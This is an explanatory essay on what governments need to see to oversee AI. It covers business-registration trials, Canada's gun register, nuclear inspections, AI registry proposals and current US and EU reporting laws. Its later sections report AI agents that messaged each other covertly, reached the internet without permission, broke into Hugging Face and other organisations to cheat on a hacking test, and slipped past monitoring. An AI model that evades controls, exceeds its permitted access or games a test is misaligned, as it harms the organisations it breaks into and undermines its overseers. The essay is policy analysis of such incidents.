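Economists have tested whether small firms will register when they have a real choice. In Sri Lanka, only a fifth of firms without paid workers were registered with any government agency. The economist Hernando de Soto had argued that burdensome rules kept such firms from registering, which implies that many would register if it were cheap and simple. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2012), in *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms*, tested this on 520 firms in Colombo and Kandy that had 1 to 14 paid employees and said they had not registered for tax purposes. They randomly assigned the firms to a control group or one of four other groups. One group got a brochure and a refund of the registration fee. The other three got the brochure and an offer of payment if they registered within a month. The payments were 10,000, 20,000 or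 40,000 rupees ($88 to $350), about half a month's, one month's and two months' profit for a typical firm.

Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?*, ran a larger trial in Benin with 3,600 businesses. Registration there was already free and took one working day, and the researchers tried adding help instead of money. The table gives the rise in registration compared with the control group. (The Sri Lankan figures cover only firms that actually received the offer.)

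| Country | What firms were offered | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Brochure and refunded fee | none |
| Sri Lanka | 10,000 or 20,000 rupees | 17–22 |
| Sri Lanka | 40,000 rupees | 48 |
| Benin | Leaflets | none |
| Benin | Visit from an adviser and help with forms | 9.6 |
| Benin | The same, plus training and help opening a bank account | 13 |
| Benin | The same, plus help in dealing with the tax office | 16.3 |

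The results are strong evidence that fees and forms are not the main obstacle. Before the Sri Lankan experiment, 61 percent of owners had said they would register if someone else paid the fee. When the researchers offered to pay it, one of 104 firms registered, compared with two in the control group. In Benin, only 2 percent of the control group registered in two years, although registering was free.

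De Mel and colleagues went back to the 29 firms that had turned down the largest offer, 40,000 rupees. Fourteen had tried to register but did not own their land and needed permission from the owner, often a temple or the government. Nine others thought registration was not worth it even for that amount, and only two of them accepted when the researchers doubled the offer.

Many of these owners were probably right about the benefits. In Benin, registered firms had no significant gains in sales or profits and were no more likely to get a loan. In Sri Lanka average profits rose, but mainly because a few firms grew quickly. Benin's government didn't gain much either. Each additional registration cost $1,200 to $2,200, when the average firm made $79 a month. *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense?* (2018), the published version of the Benin study, found that the cost was more than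 the extra tax the firms would pay over the next decade.

### Canada's gun register

Canada used the law instead of payments. A 1995 act required gun owners to get a licence and register every gun, including ordinary rifles and shotguns. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) put the net cost of licensing and registration up to March 2005 at 946 million Canadian dollars. The agency in charge estimated that almost 90 percent of owners had complied with the licensing rules, but left the estimate out of its next report because the underlying data were getting old. The estimate covers owners, not guns, so it doesn't show how many guns were missing from the register, though there are signs that many were. Owners had until the start of 2003 to re-register about 1.2 million restricted and prohibited guns from an older register, but in 2006 they still hadn't re-registered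 about half of them. Some of those guns may no longer have existed, since many of the old records were out of date.

A good register is *complete*, meaning that it lists everything it should, and *correct*, meaning that its entries are true. Canada gave up some correctness to make its gun register more complete. To encourage people to register before the deadline, the government accepted entries that left out the gun's model or exact barrel length, and it didn't check the descriptions. It planned to correct them when the guns changed hands. After October 2004, almost 142,000 guns changed hands and were checked for the first time. The make was wrong for 12 percent of them, the firing mechanism for 9 percent and the serial number for 3 percent, but the legal class was wrong for only 0.1 percent. The register was therefore more reliable for determining which kind of licence an owner needed than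 for identifying a gun the police had found.

The Auditor General did not examine whether the programme made anyone safer, so the audit can't settle the political argument over it. Later in 2006 the Auditor General told a House of Commons (2006) committee that the government had introduced a bill to abolish the long-gun register. Parliament abolished the register in 2012.

### Why some registers fill

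Fees seem to matter less than what people expect to happen once they are registered. Only 13 percent of the Sri Lankan owners thought the initial cost of registering was high, while 46 percent mentioned taxes or visits from tax officials, and 24 percent mentioned labour inspectors or social security payments for their workers. Some of these fears were mistaken, since a firm with the typical profit owed no income tax and the registration office had no formal communication with the labour agency. Only 2 percent of owners knew that a business earning 100,000 rupees a year would pay no tax.

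Better information might therefore help, but the brochures had no effect, and some owners have good reason for doubt. In Benin, tax inspectors estimated what a business could pay partly from how it looked, and more than 70 percent of firms said it was hard to know their tax in advance. That may be why the offer of help with the tax office raised registration further. In an experiment in Malawi, Benhassine and colleagues report, 75 percent of firms obtained a business certificate when researchers helped them join a company register, but information and free registration had no effect on tax registration. People will more readily join a register with a narrow purpose, but the government learns less from it, and owners have to believe that the purpose will stay narrow. Past governments have used population registers to persecute people, so a promise about today's use may not be enough.

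Whether people register also depends on whether anyone asks for proof. Sri Lankan firms needed a registration certificate to open a bank account in the firm's name, and to sell to the government or to larger companies that required formal receipts. Small firms could mostly manage without these. Officials seldom asked for proof either. Among unregistered firms with 1 to 10 paid workers, 2 percent had had a visit from the registration office in the past year, and fewer than 0.5 percent had paid a fine or bribe for being unregistered. Registration rose with size, from 20 percent of firms without paid workers to 68 percent of those with five. Larger firms differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that customers' and banks' requirements caused the increase. Canada's gun owners fit the same pattern. They needed a licence to buy ammunition, which may help explain why so many had one, but an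 owner who kept a rifle at home never had to hand it to anyone who might check its registration.

For AI, the equivalent check could come from customers, such as hospitals that ask whether a model is on a register before they buy access to it.

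## What do regulators need to see about AI, and could they manage without it?

A register of AI models would cost money to run and require companies to disclose information they keep private, so it is worth having only if governments need that information. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments do need it, and that registration should come before any other rule for advanced AI.

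### The argument for seeing first

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Oversight means applying rules to particular companies, products and acts.
2. An authority can apply a rule only to things it knows about.
3. AI developers know what they are building and don't have to tell the government.
4. The government must therefore begin by creating a way to find out.

Most regulation works as step 1 describes. Safety inspectors, for example, visit particular factories and check particular machines. But a government can also reduce harm without dealing with whoever might cause it. Better locks make a town safer even from burglars the police have never identified.

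Step 2 is true at the moment of enforcement but not always before then. A legislature can forbid fraud without a list of fraudsters, as long as the police can later trace each fraud to the culprit and society can bear the damage in the meantime.

Step 3 was almost literally true in July 2023. Hadfield and colleagues wrote then that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose, and that companies could only guess what their competitors had. The step is weaker now that the European Union and some other governments require some disclosure.

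Step 4 is doubtful because governments sometimes act before they can see much. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend access, in effect worldwide, to Anthropic's model Fable 5. It had no register to consult. According to *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way's case for compulsory vetting, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. So a government can stop a model without a register, at least when a well-known company controls access to it. But the officials acted on the information that happened to reach them, and had not established that Fable was riskier than the models they left alone.

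### Governing with less information

Instead of keeping a register, a government could wait for harm and let the injured sue. Companies that expect to pay for damage have a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to know how they prevent it. Plaintiffs in the United States have already brought wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies over the suicides of young people.

Liability works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an AI system and finds a defendant. Hadfield points out that the courts themselves rely on registers to find defendants, because a lawsuit normally begins with a registered name and an address for the legal papers. The defendant must also be able to pay, so the threat of damages deters too little when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Liability can also make a company less willing to look for problems. Kolt, Anderljung and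 colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that developers who must disclose their safety tests may test less rigorously. They suggest a safe harbour that legally protects companies that report in good faith.

*From Planning to Prototypes* (Johns, 2019) challenges Scott's account of government more directly. Johns studied development work, including at a data laboratory in Jakarta. Governments and aid agencies there used to begin with maps, censuses and national plans. Increasingly, they draw on large stores of digital data and release rough versions of a policy to learn from what happens. Johns concludes that legibility is no longer a precondition for action. An AI regulator could likewise issue a provisional rule for, say, chatbots that give medical advice, and revise it every few months. It would not have to survey every model first, but it would need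 to know who had followed the rule and what had changed, and developers hold much of that data. Experimenting is also safer where a government can undo its mistakes.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give the technical work to licensed private regulators. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it is without AI. Several competing firms would turn the outcome into tests and procedures. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms and meet its requirements, and the government would revoke the licence of any firm whose methods didn't achieve the outcome. FINRA, a private organisation supervised by a government agency, plays a similar role in the US securities industry. It writes rules for its member brokers and can fine or expel them, but unlike the proposed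 regulators, it has no competitors.

Under this scheme officials would need a list of the developers that must hire a regulator and evidence that each regulator's methods work, but they would not have to understand every model. Hadfield expects private regulators to be easier to monitor than developers, because there would be fewer of them and the government could demand data as a condition of the licence. However, private regulators would compete for developers' business, which rewards leniency unless someone notices. Hadfield answers that a regulator that fails loses all its customers, and that its rivals have a reason to expose it. This is convincing for self-driving cars, where the government can count crashes, but less convincing for biological weapons, because nobody can count the attacks that a lax test made slightly more likely. Officials would have to assess the tests directly, which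 would take much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond making models safe and restricting who has them. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack without knowing which model the attacker used.

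Resilience requires the least information about individual models. But Kapoor and colleagues also say that adapting to AI will take evidence about how fast it is improving, how quickly people are adopting it and what slows its effects. They want early warning of developments such as automated AI research, which they plan to look for by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. Outsiders can run such tests only on models they have access to, and automated AI research would probably appear first in models that developers use only inside the company.

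The precondition argument, "you can't regulate what you can't see", therefore holds only in a weaker form. Governments can do a good deal without a register of models, but each alternative still requires some information, and the information needed depends on the decision officials have to make.

### Eight things to see

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator could then start with a short list of companies, but other decisions call for different lists. The table sets out eight things a government might want to see. Its last two columns are rough judgements. "Declared" means that officials mostly have to rely on what someone tells them.

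| What to see | Decision it informs | Who has the information | Observed or declared | Out of date in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whom to supervise and whom to call in an emergency | Companies, investors, business registries | Large ones observed, small ones declared | Months to years |
| Compute | Where to look for large training runs | Chip sellers, data centre owners, cloud companies | Buildings observed, their use declared | Months |
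| Models | Which systems a rule covers | Developers and companies that host models | Released ones observed, others declared | Weeks to months |
| Test results | Whether to restrict or delay a model | Developers and outside testers | Declared, unless officials can repeat the test | Weeks, or at the next change to the model |
| Internal use | Whether a company relies on AI that no outsider has checked | The developer | Declared | Days to weeks |
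| Autonomous agents | Who answers for a contract or an injury | Users, developers, online platforms | Actions observed, the person responsible declared | Minutes to days |
| Incidents | What to fix and whom to warn | Developers, users, victims | Serious harm often observed, near misses declared | Days for a warning, years for a lesson |
| Everyday uses | How to adapt schools, hospitals and job programmes | Users, employers, companies that host models | Estimated from surveys | Months |

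Internal use looks like the hardest to check, because the information changes quickly and often only the developer has it, as with the income that Danish taxpayers reported themselves. Near misses are hard to check for similar reasons. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports as of 2024, but Kolt and colleagues note that it covers only tangible harm from systems already in use. If a company's staff find and fix a dangerous fault the day before a release, outsiders may never hear of it.

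Kolt and colleagues divide what developers could report according to who should receive it. Details of how a company builds its models, including training runs that it is still planning, would go only to the government. Information about risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided that those developers contributed reports of their own. This arrangement protects trade secrets and discourages companies from taking information without giving any. The boundary isn't clean, however. The paper concedes that a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable, so it is unclear whether competitors should see it. (Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting.)

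When companies should report information depends partly on how quickly it goes out of date. An annual return would be enough for a list of developers, but a test result may no longer apply once the developer has trained the model further. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due at fixed times, such as a set number of days before release, or when a model reaches a certain level of ability or risk. Reporting based on ability or risk would catch more of what matters, but the levels are harder to define.

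Reports are also useless to an agency that can't understand or act on them, as Ecuador's tax authority found with its mismatched returns. Kolt and colleagues say a government body receiving such reports needs good security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. Third Way thinks CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, can't assess models reliably on its $15 million budget.

### A register of models

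The register that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would cover mainly the "models" row of the table and some of the "test results" row. A developer would have to give the government:

- the size of the model, measured by its training compute, the quantity of its training data and the number of its weights
- the kind of data it learned from and where the data came from
- the tests the developer had run on its behaviour and safety
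- what the developer knew about its abilities and risks.

The developer would keep the model and the training data, and the model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield and colleagues suggested a threshold slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and expected it to move. They did not claim that danger began at that level. The threshold was meant to mark the point where the government's knowledge ran out. (Whether compute is a good way to draw such a line is a separate question.)

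Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential register with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Companies have less reason to withhold commercial details from a confidential register, but outside researchers can't check it for false entries. The register would also hold every leading developer's secrets in one place, so hackers would have good reason to attack it.

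The proposal relies on buyers for much of its enforcement. In the United States, an employer must check that a new employee is allowed to work, and a bank must check that a company opening an account is registered. Similarly, a business buying access to an AI model would have to check that the model was on the register or face a penalty. An unregistered developer would lose customers without the government having to find it. Foreign developers would also have to register to sell to local businesses. The 2023 version would have made it illegal for anyone, including individuals, to use an unregistered model. Hadfield's later version puts the duty on commercial buyers, which is easier to enforce.

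Banks and larger customers played a similar role for small firms in Sri Lanka. But buyers of AI would do less than Danish employers, whose reports let the tax agency check what people declare. A hospital would confirm only that a model was on the list and could not tell whether the developer had described it truthfully.

The buyer's duty would also give the government an off-switch. Suppose Alder, the invented company from the first section, has registered its model Heron, and a hospital pays for hosted access. The hospital's software checks the register each time it sends Heron a question. Then another developer reports that its own model has a dangerous ability that Alder has never tested Heron for. The government suspends Heron's registration, the next check fails, and the hospital's software stops using the model. Every other customer's software does the same, so officials don't need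 to know who the customers are.

The switch works less well if the hospital has downloaded Heron and runs it on its own machines. That copy will keep working unless the law requires the hospital to check and someone enforces that law. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check models they download for their own use, partly because open-weight models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4. That reason weakens as open-weight models improve.

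Neither registry proposal does much about models that have no buyers. Hadfield's applies to developers that want to deploy a model in the country. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further and would have developers report a model before its public deployment. A company that kept its most capable model for its own engineers might not have to register it, and no customer would ask to see the registration.

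### A register of agents

An *AI agent* is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, suggested testing agents by asking them to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Hadfield observes that passing might require an agent to sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space, hire people and set prices. If the agent failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

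The agents of mid-2025 were easy to trace to their users. OpenAI's Operator, for instance, could not buy groceries until the user had entered a name and card details. An agent that works for days without its user may leave no such record.

Hadfield's model is corporate registration, which spares an unpaid supplier from tracking down a company's shareholders. A register of AI agents would serve the same purpose, and it would have to be public so that people dealing with an agent could consult it. If the law made the user or developer liable for the agent's actions, the entry would name that person or business. If the law treated the agent itself as a legal person, able to own property and be sued, the entry would also have to link the agent to its assets. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and the government could cut the agent off from trade by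 revoking its registration.

Counting agents would be harder than counting corporations. A company may keep one registration for decades, while a user can start a thousand copies of an agent and shut them down the same afternoon. It would probably be more practical to register the person responsible once and have every copy carry that person's number, much as the plates on a fleet of lorries all lead to one owner.

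### The nuclear sites that Iraq left out

A developer could truthfully describe every model it registered but not register the one that mattered. Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with this problem. They were good at checking whether a country's declarations were correct but poor at checking whether they were complete.

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect it. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that for the first twenty years of these inspections, the agency in practice checked declared material at declared facilities and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

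Iraq had joined the treaty and declared a research centre at Tuwaitha. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's Iraq office, describes the inspections there in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an interview for PNNL, a US national laboratory. Inspectors had access to four locations at the centre and came twice a year, in April and November. They did not inspect most of the buildings, and Iraq could use even the inspected ones for something else between visits. An inspector could have accounted for all the declared material and truthfully reported that nothing was missing. According to Baute's *Timeline Iraq* (2004), the country's weapons programme went undetected for a decade. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. The Washington Institute reports that they found nuclear activities at thirty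 sites, of which Iraq had declared one.

The IAEA changed its methods in response. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform, describes it in the agency's bulletin (IAEA 2003). Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an Additional Protocol that requires them to declare much more, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples elsewhere. The agency's analysts then compare the declarations with satellite images, trade journals and information from other governments. They might check, for example, whether a country imports more equipment than its declared programme could use. They used to judge only individual facilities, and now they also judge the country as a whole.

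Inspectors have used the new powers to find things that the old inspections would have missed. In 2019 and 2020 they visited three undeclared locations in Iran, and the IAEA reported man-made uranium particles at each. But it is still hard to prove that a declaration is complete. In 2024 the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries with both a full inspection agreement and the protocol in force. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. The agency relies on extensive monitoring to reach such conclusions. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

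Inspectors also need the country's cooperation. South Africa helped the IAEA through a long and eventually successful check of its first declaration, whereas North Korea cooperated only until inspectors found problems. In February 2026, after attacks on its territory, Iran wrote that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), the agency stopped all verification in Iran after 28 February.

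Iraq's two main methods of enriching uranium show where an AI regulator might look. Iraq bought equipment for gas centrifuges wherever it could, and Baute thinks the IAEA could have noticed this from public sources in the late 1980s. It made almost everything for electromagnetic separation itself, and hardly anyone outside the programme knew about it. Similarly, an AI developer leaves records with its suppliers when it orders thousands of chips or rents a data centre, but far fewer when it improves a model on machines it already owns. Copying a model's weights is also harder to detect than taking uranium from a store, because the original is unchanged and there is no shortfall in the accounts.

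Poor information can also make a government see danger where there is none. Inspectors were absent from Iraq for nearly four years from December 1998. Satellite images could not show what was happening inside buildings, and Baute recalls that people took even the most pessimistic speculation at face value. When the inspectors returned, they made 247 inspections at 147 sites and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Baute had a stake in defending the inspections, but the search the invading countries carried out afterwards did not contradict the inspectors' finding. An official who can't check an alarming rumour about an AI model may likewise act on it, which may be a reason for developers to reconsider their objections to oversight.

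### How large a gap is tolerable?

A tax office can tolerate an incomplete register. Suppose 1,000 firms owe $10,000 each and 950 of them are registered. The office collects $9.5 million of the $10 million due. If finding the other 50 firms would cost more than the missing $500,000, the office may reasonably decide not to look for them.

Now suppose that twenty developers can train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and that nineteen are on the register. Coverage is again 95 percent. If developer $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

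$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{20}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose nineteen of the developers are careful, with a chance of 0.1 percent each, and one is reckless, with a chance of 10 percent. Supervision would cut the reckless developer's chance to 0.1 percent and, for simplicity, would not change the others'. If only the nineteen careful developers register, $P$ is 11.7 percent, the same as with no register. $P$ falls to 2.0 percent if all twenty register, and also if only the reckless one does, which is coverage of 5 percent.

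The numbers are invented, and the result depends on which developers are unsupervised. If all twenty were equally reckless, supervising nineteen of them would cut the yearly risk from 88 percent to 11.7 percent. But developers with something to hide have more reason not to register. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most of those who comply will mean no harm, and argue that registration will help to reveal the rest. It would narrow the search, but officials couldn't tell from the register alone whether any unregistered developers existed. For that they would need other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use or reports from former employees.

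Most rows of the table don't require this effort. To decide how schools should adapt to AI, a government needs to know roughly how many pupils use it and what for. It could learn this by surveying a few thousand randomly chosen pupils, with coverage far below 95 percent and without recording what any named child had typed.

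## What do current laws let governments see inside AI companies?

Three U.S. states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report certain accidents, but officials have no regular way to check what the companies tell them. The European Union has had stronger powers since August 2026 and is only starting to use them. Under all these laws, governments learn more about the models a company sells than about those it uses only internally.

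### Who must tell whom

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Each developer calculates its own total. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (roughly, risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and publish their risk assessments when they release a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, it sets no specific standards for these documents. A company has to explain its approach and follow its own plan, but the plan can lawfully be weak.

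New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The table compares the two state laws with EU and US federal law.

| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | When | Who can check |
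|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety plans and model reports to the public; incidents and summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a company filing, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months; filing every two years | The new office can make rules and impose some fines, but no outsider verifies the reports |
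| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | Reports when a model goes on the market; incidents "without undue delay" | The AI Office can demand documents, test models and seek changes |
| US federal securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, to the public | Four business days after the company decides that the incident matters | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

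A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that it has New York's 72-hour deadline and essentially California's definition of an incident. None of the three states registers the algorithms or chatbots themselves, as China does.

The US federal government relies mainly on promises from AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Fischer and Presta, commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty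 to disclose alarming behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Older laws apply only if something else has happened too, such as a leak of personal data or a misleading claim to consumers.

### New York's list of developers

New York will soon require large frontier developers to register with the state. Section 1428 of its General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Hadfield's observation that the United States registers AI only through ordinary business and product registrations will then be out of date.

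The filing identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. Section 1428 doesn't require the company to name its models or report how much compute they took or what they can do, although the office may ask for more. If the invented company Alder filed only what the section lists, officials wouldn't learn from the filing that Heron exists.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million. Other parts of the act allow fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so the daily penalty isn't the only deterrent. But section 1428 doesn't require customers to check the list before they buy, which Hadfield and colleagues expected to be the main way a register would be enforced. The register will probably work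 anyway for the few companies large enough to qualify, because they are already well known.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, whether or not it releases them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reported that AI writes about 90 percent of the company's internal code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal systems can be riskier than the ones a company sells. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let a system run code on company servers or start training runs, which outside customers cannot do. Customers, researchers and journalists might notice faults in a public product, but they never see the internal systems.

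Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps.

It is often unclear which internal systems the laws cover. California's and New York's rules on internal use depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines. The EU act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. If Alder's engineers use an unreleased version of Heron to design its successor, Alder and an official could disagree about whether this is exempt research. The federal bill would avoid the ambiguity by excluding internal systems from its enforcement.

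Assessments also describe a system at one moment, while internal systems keep changing. Customer products have versions and release dates, so a regulator can ask for a new assessment with each version. Engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems at any time. California and New York ask for summaries every three months and don't define which changes require an earlier update. The EU asks for a new assessment after a "material" change, but the company decides which changes are material.

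The third gap is circular because officials need information to oversee companies, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Officials could use the federal bill to demand a model's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and outsiders have no sign that an internal model exists. California officials receive a summary of the company's risk assessment but not the test results behind it, so they can't easily tell what else to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

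New York officials will be able to use the state's list to see which companies to question, but not which systems to ask about. EU officials can now demand documents, but they still need some reason to ask for a particular one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident involving an internal model tested these laws in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach.

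In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it added that the more capable model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account.

In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other on a shared server, and one reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team removed some of the agents' access and later rebuilt the server, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the messages or see their significance. OpenAI then resumed a test of the models' hacking ability. Agents stuck on the questions looked for the answers elsewhere, and by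 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI disclosed what had happened within about a day of understanding it, well inside New York's 72-hour limit. Most of the delay came before OpenAI understood. The first signs reached one of its teams about six weeks before the break-in, but a reporting deadline could not have helped until the people in charge recognised them.

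OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under New York's definition, which is essentially the same, an incident counts if death or injury results from someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from a developer losing control of a model. It also counts if a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The attack didn't qualify because it killed or injured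 nobody and did no serious damage to property.

One other kind of incident, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but an official would have to decide whether they had deceived OpenAI, and whether breaking into a company to cheat on a test showed a greater risk of mass deaths. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI agent's escape so far has clearly met the states' definition.

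OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The EU act defines a serious incident by its results, including death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. Kwon and Casper read the rules more broadly, as covering incidents throughout a model's life. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, which weakens the argument that the incident involved only unreleased research.

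The EU's information was also incomplete. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers had revealed the activity and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI has since reported that incident to the AI Office.

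Other governments had to rely on OpenAI's judgement too. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI found that an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

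Unlike California's officials, the EU's AI Office could respond by asking for more information. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials may question a company's staff. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the office's requests covered subjects including security, outside evaluation and the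 monitoring of models. It is still disputed whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing, so the companies might challenge the AI Office's authority to request this information.

### Near misses, investigations and records

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for a research organisation that studies AI policy, observes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents broke into and the developers' own announcements. Several places already required incident reports, so Kara takes this as a sign of serious gaps in the requirements. The brief makes seven proposals:

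- Companies should have to report near misses as well as harm.
- The duty should cover training, testing and internal use.
- Independent investigators should examine the most serious incidents and near misses.
- It should be easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- The law should specify which records developers have to keep.
- Governments should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
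- Developers should have to plan how to fix the failure, officials should check that they do, and other companies should learn from it.

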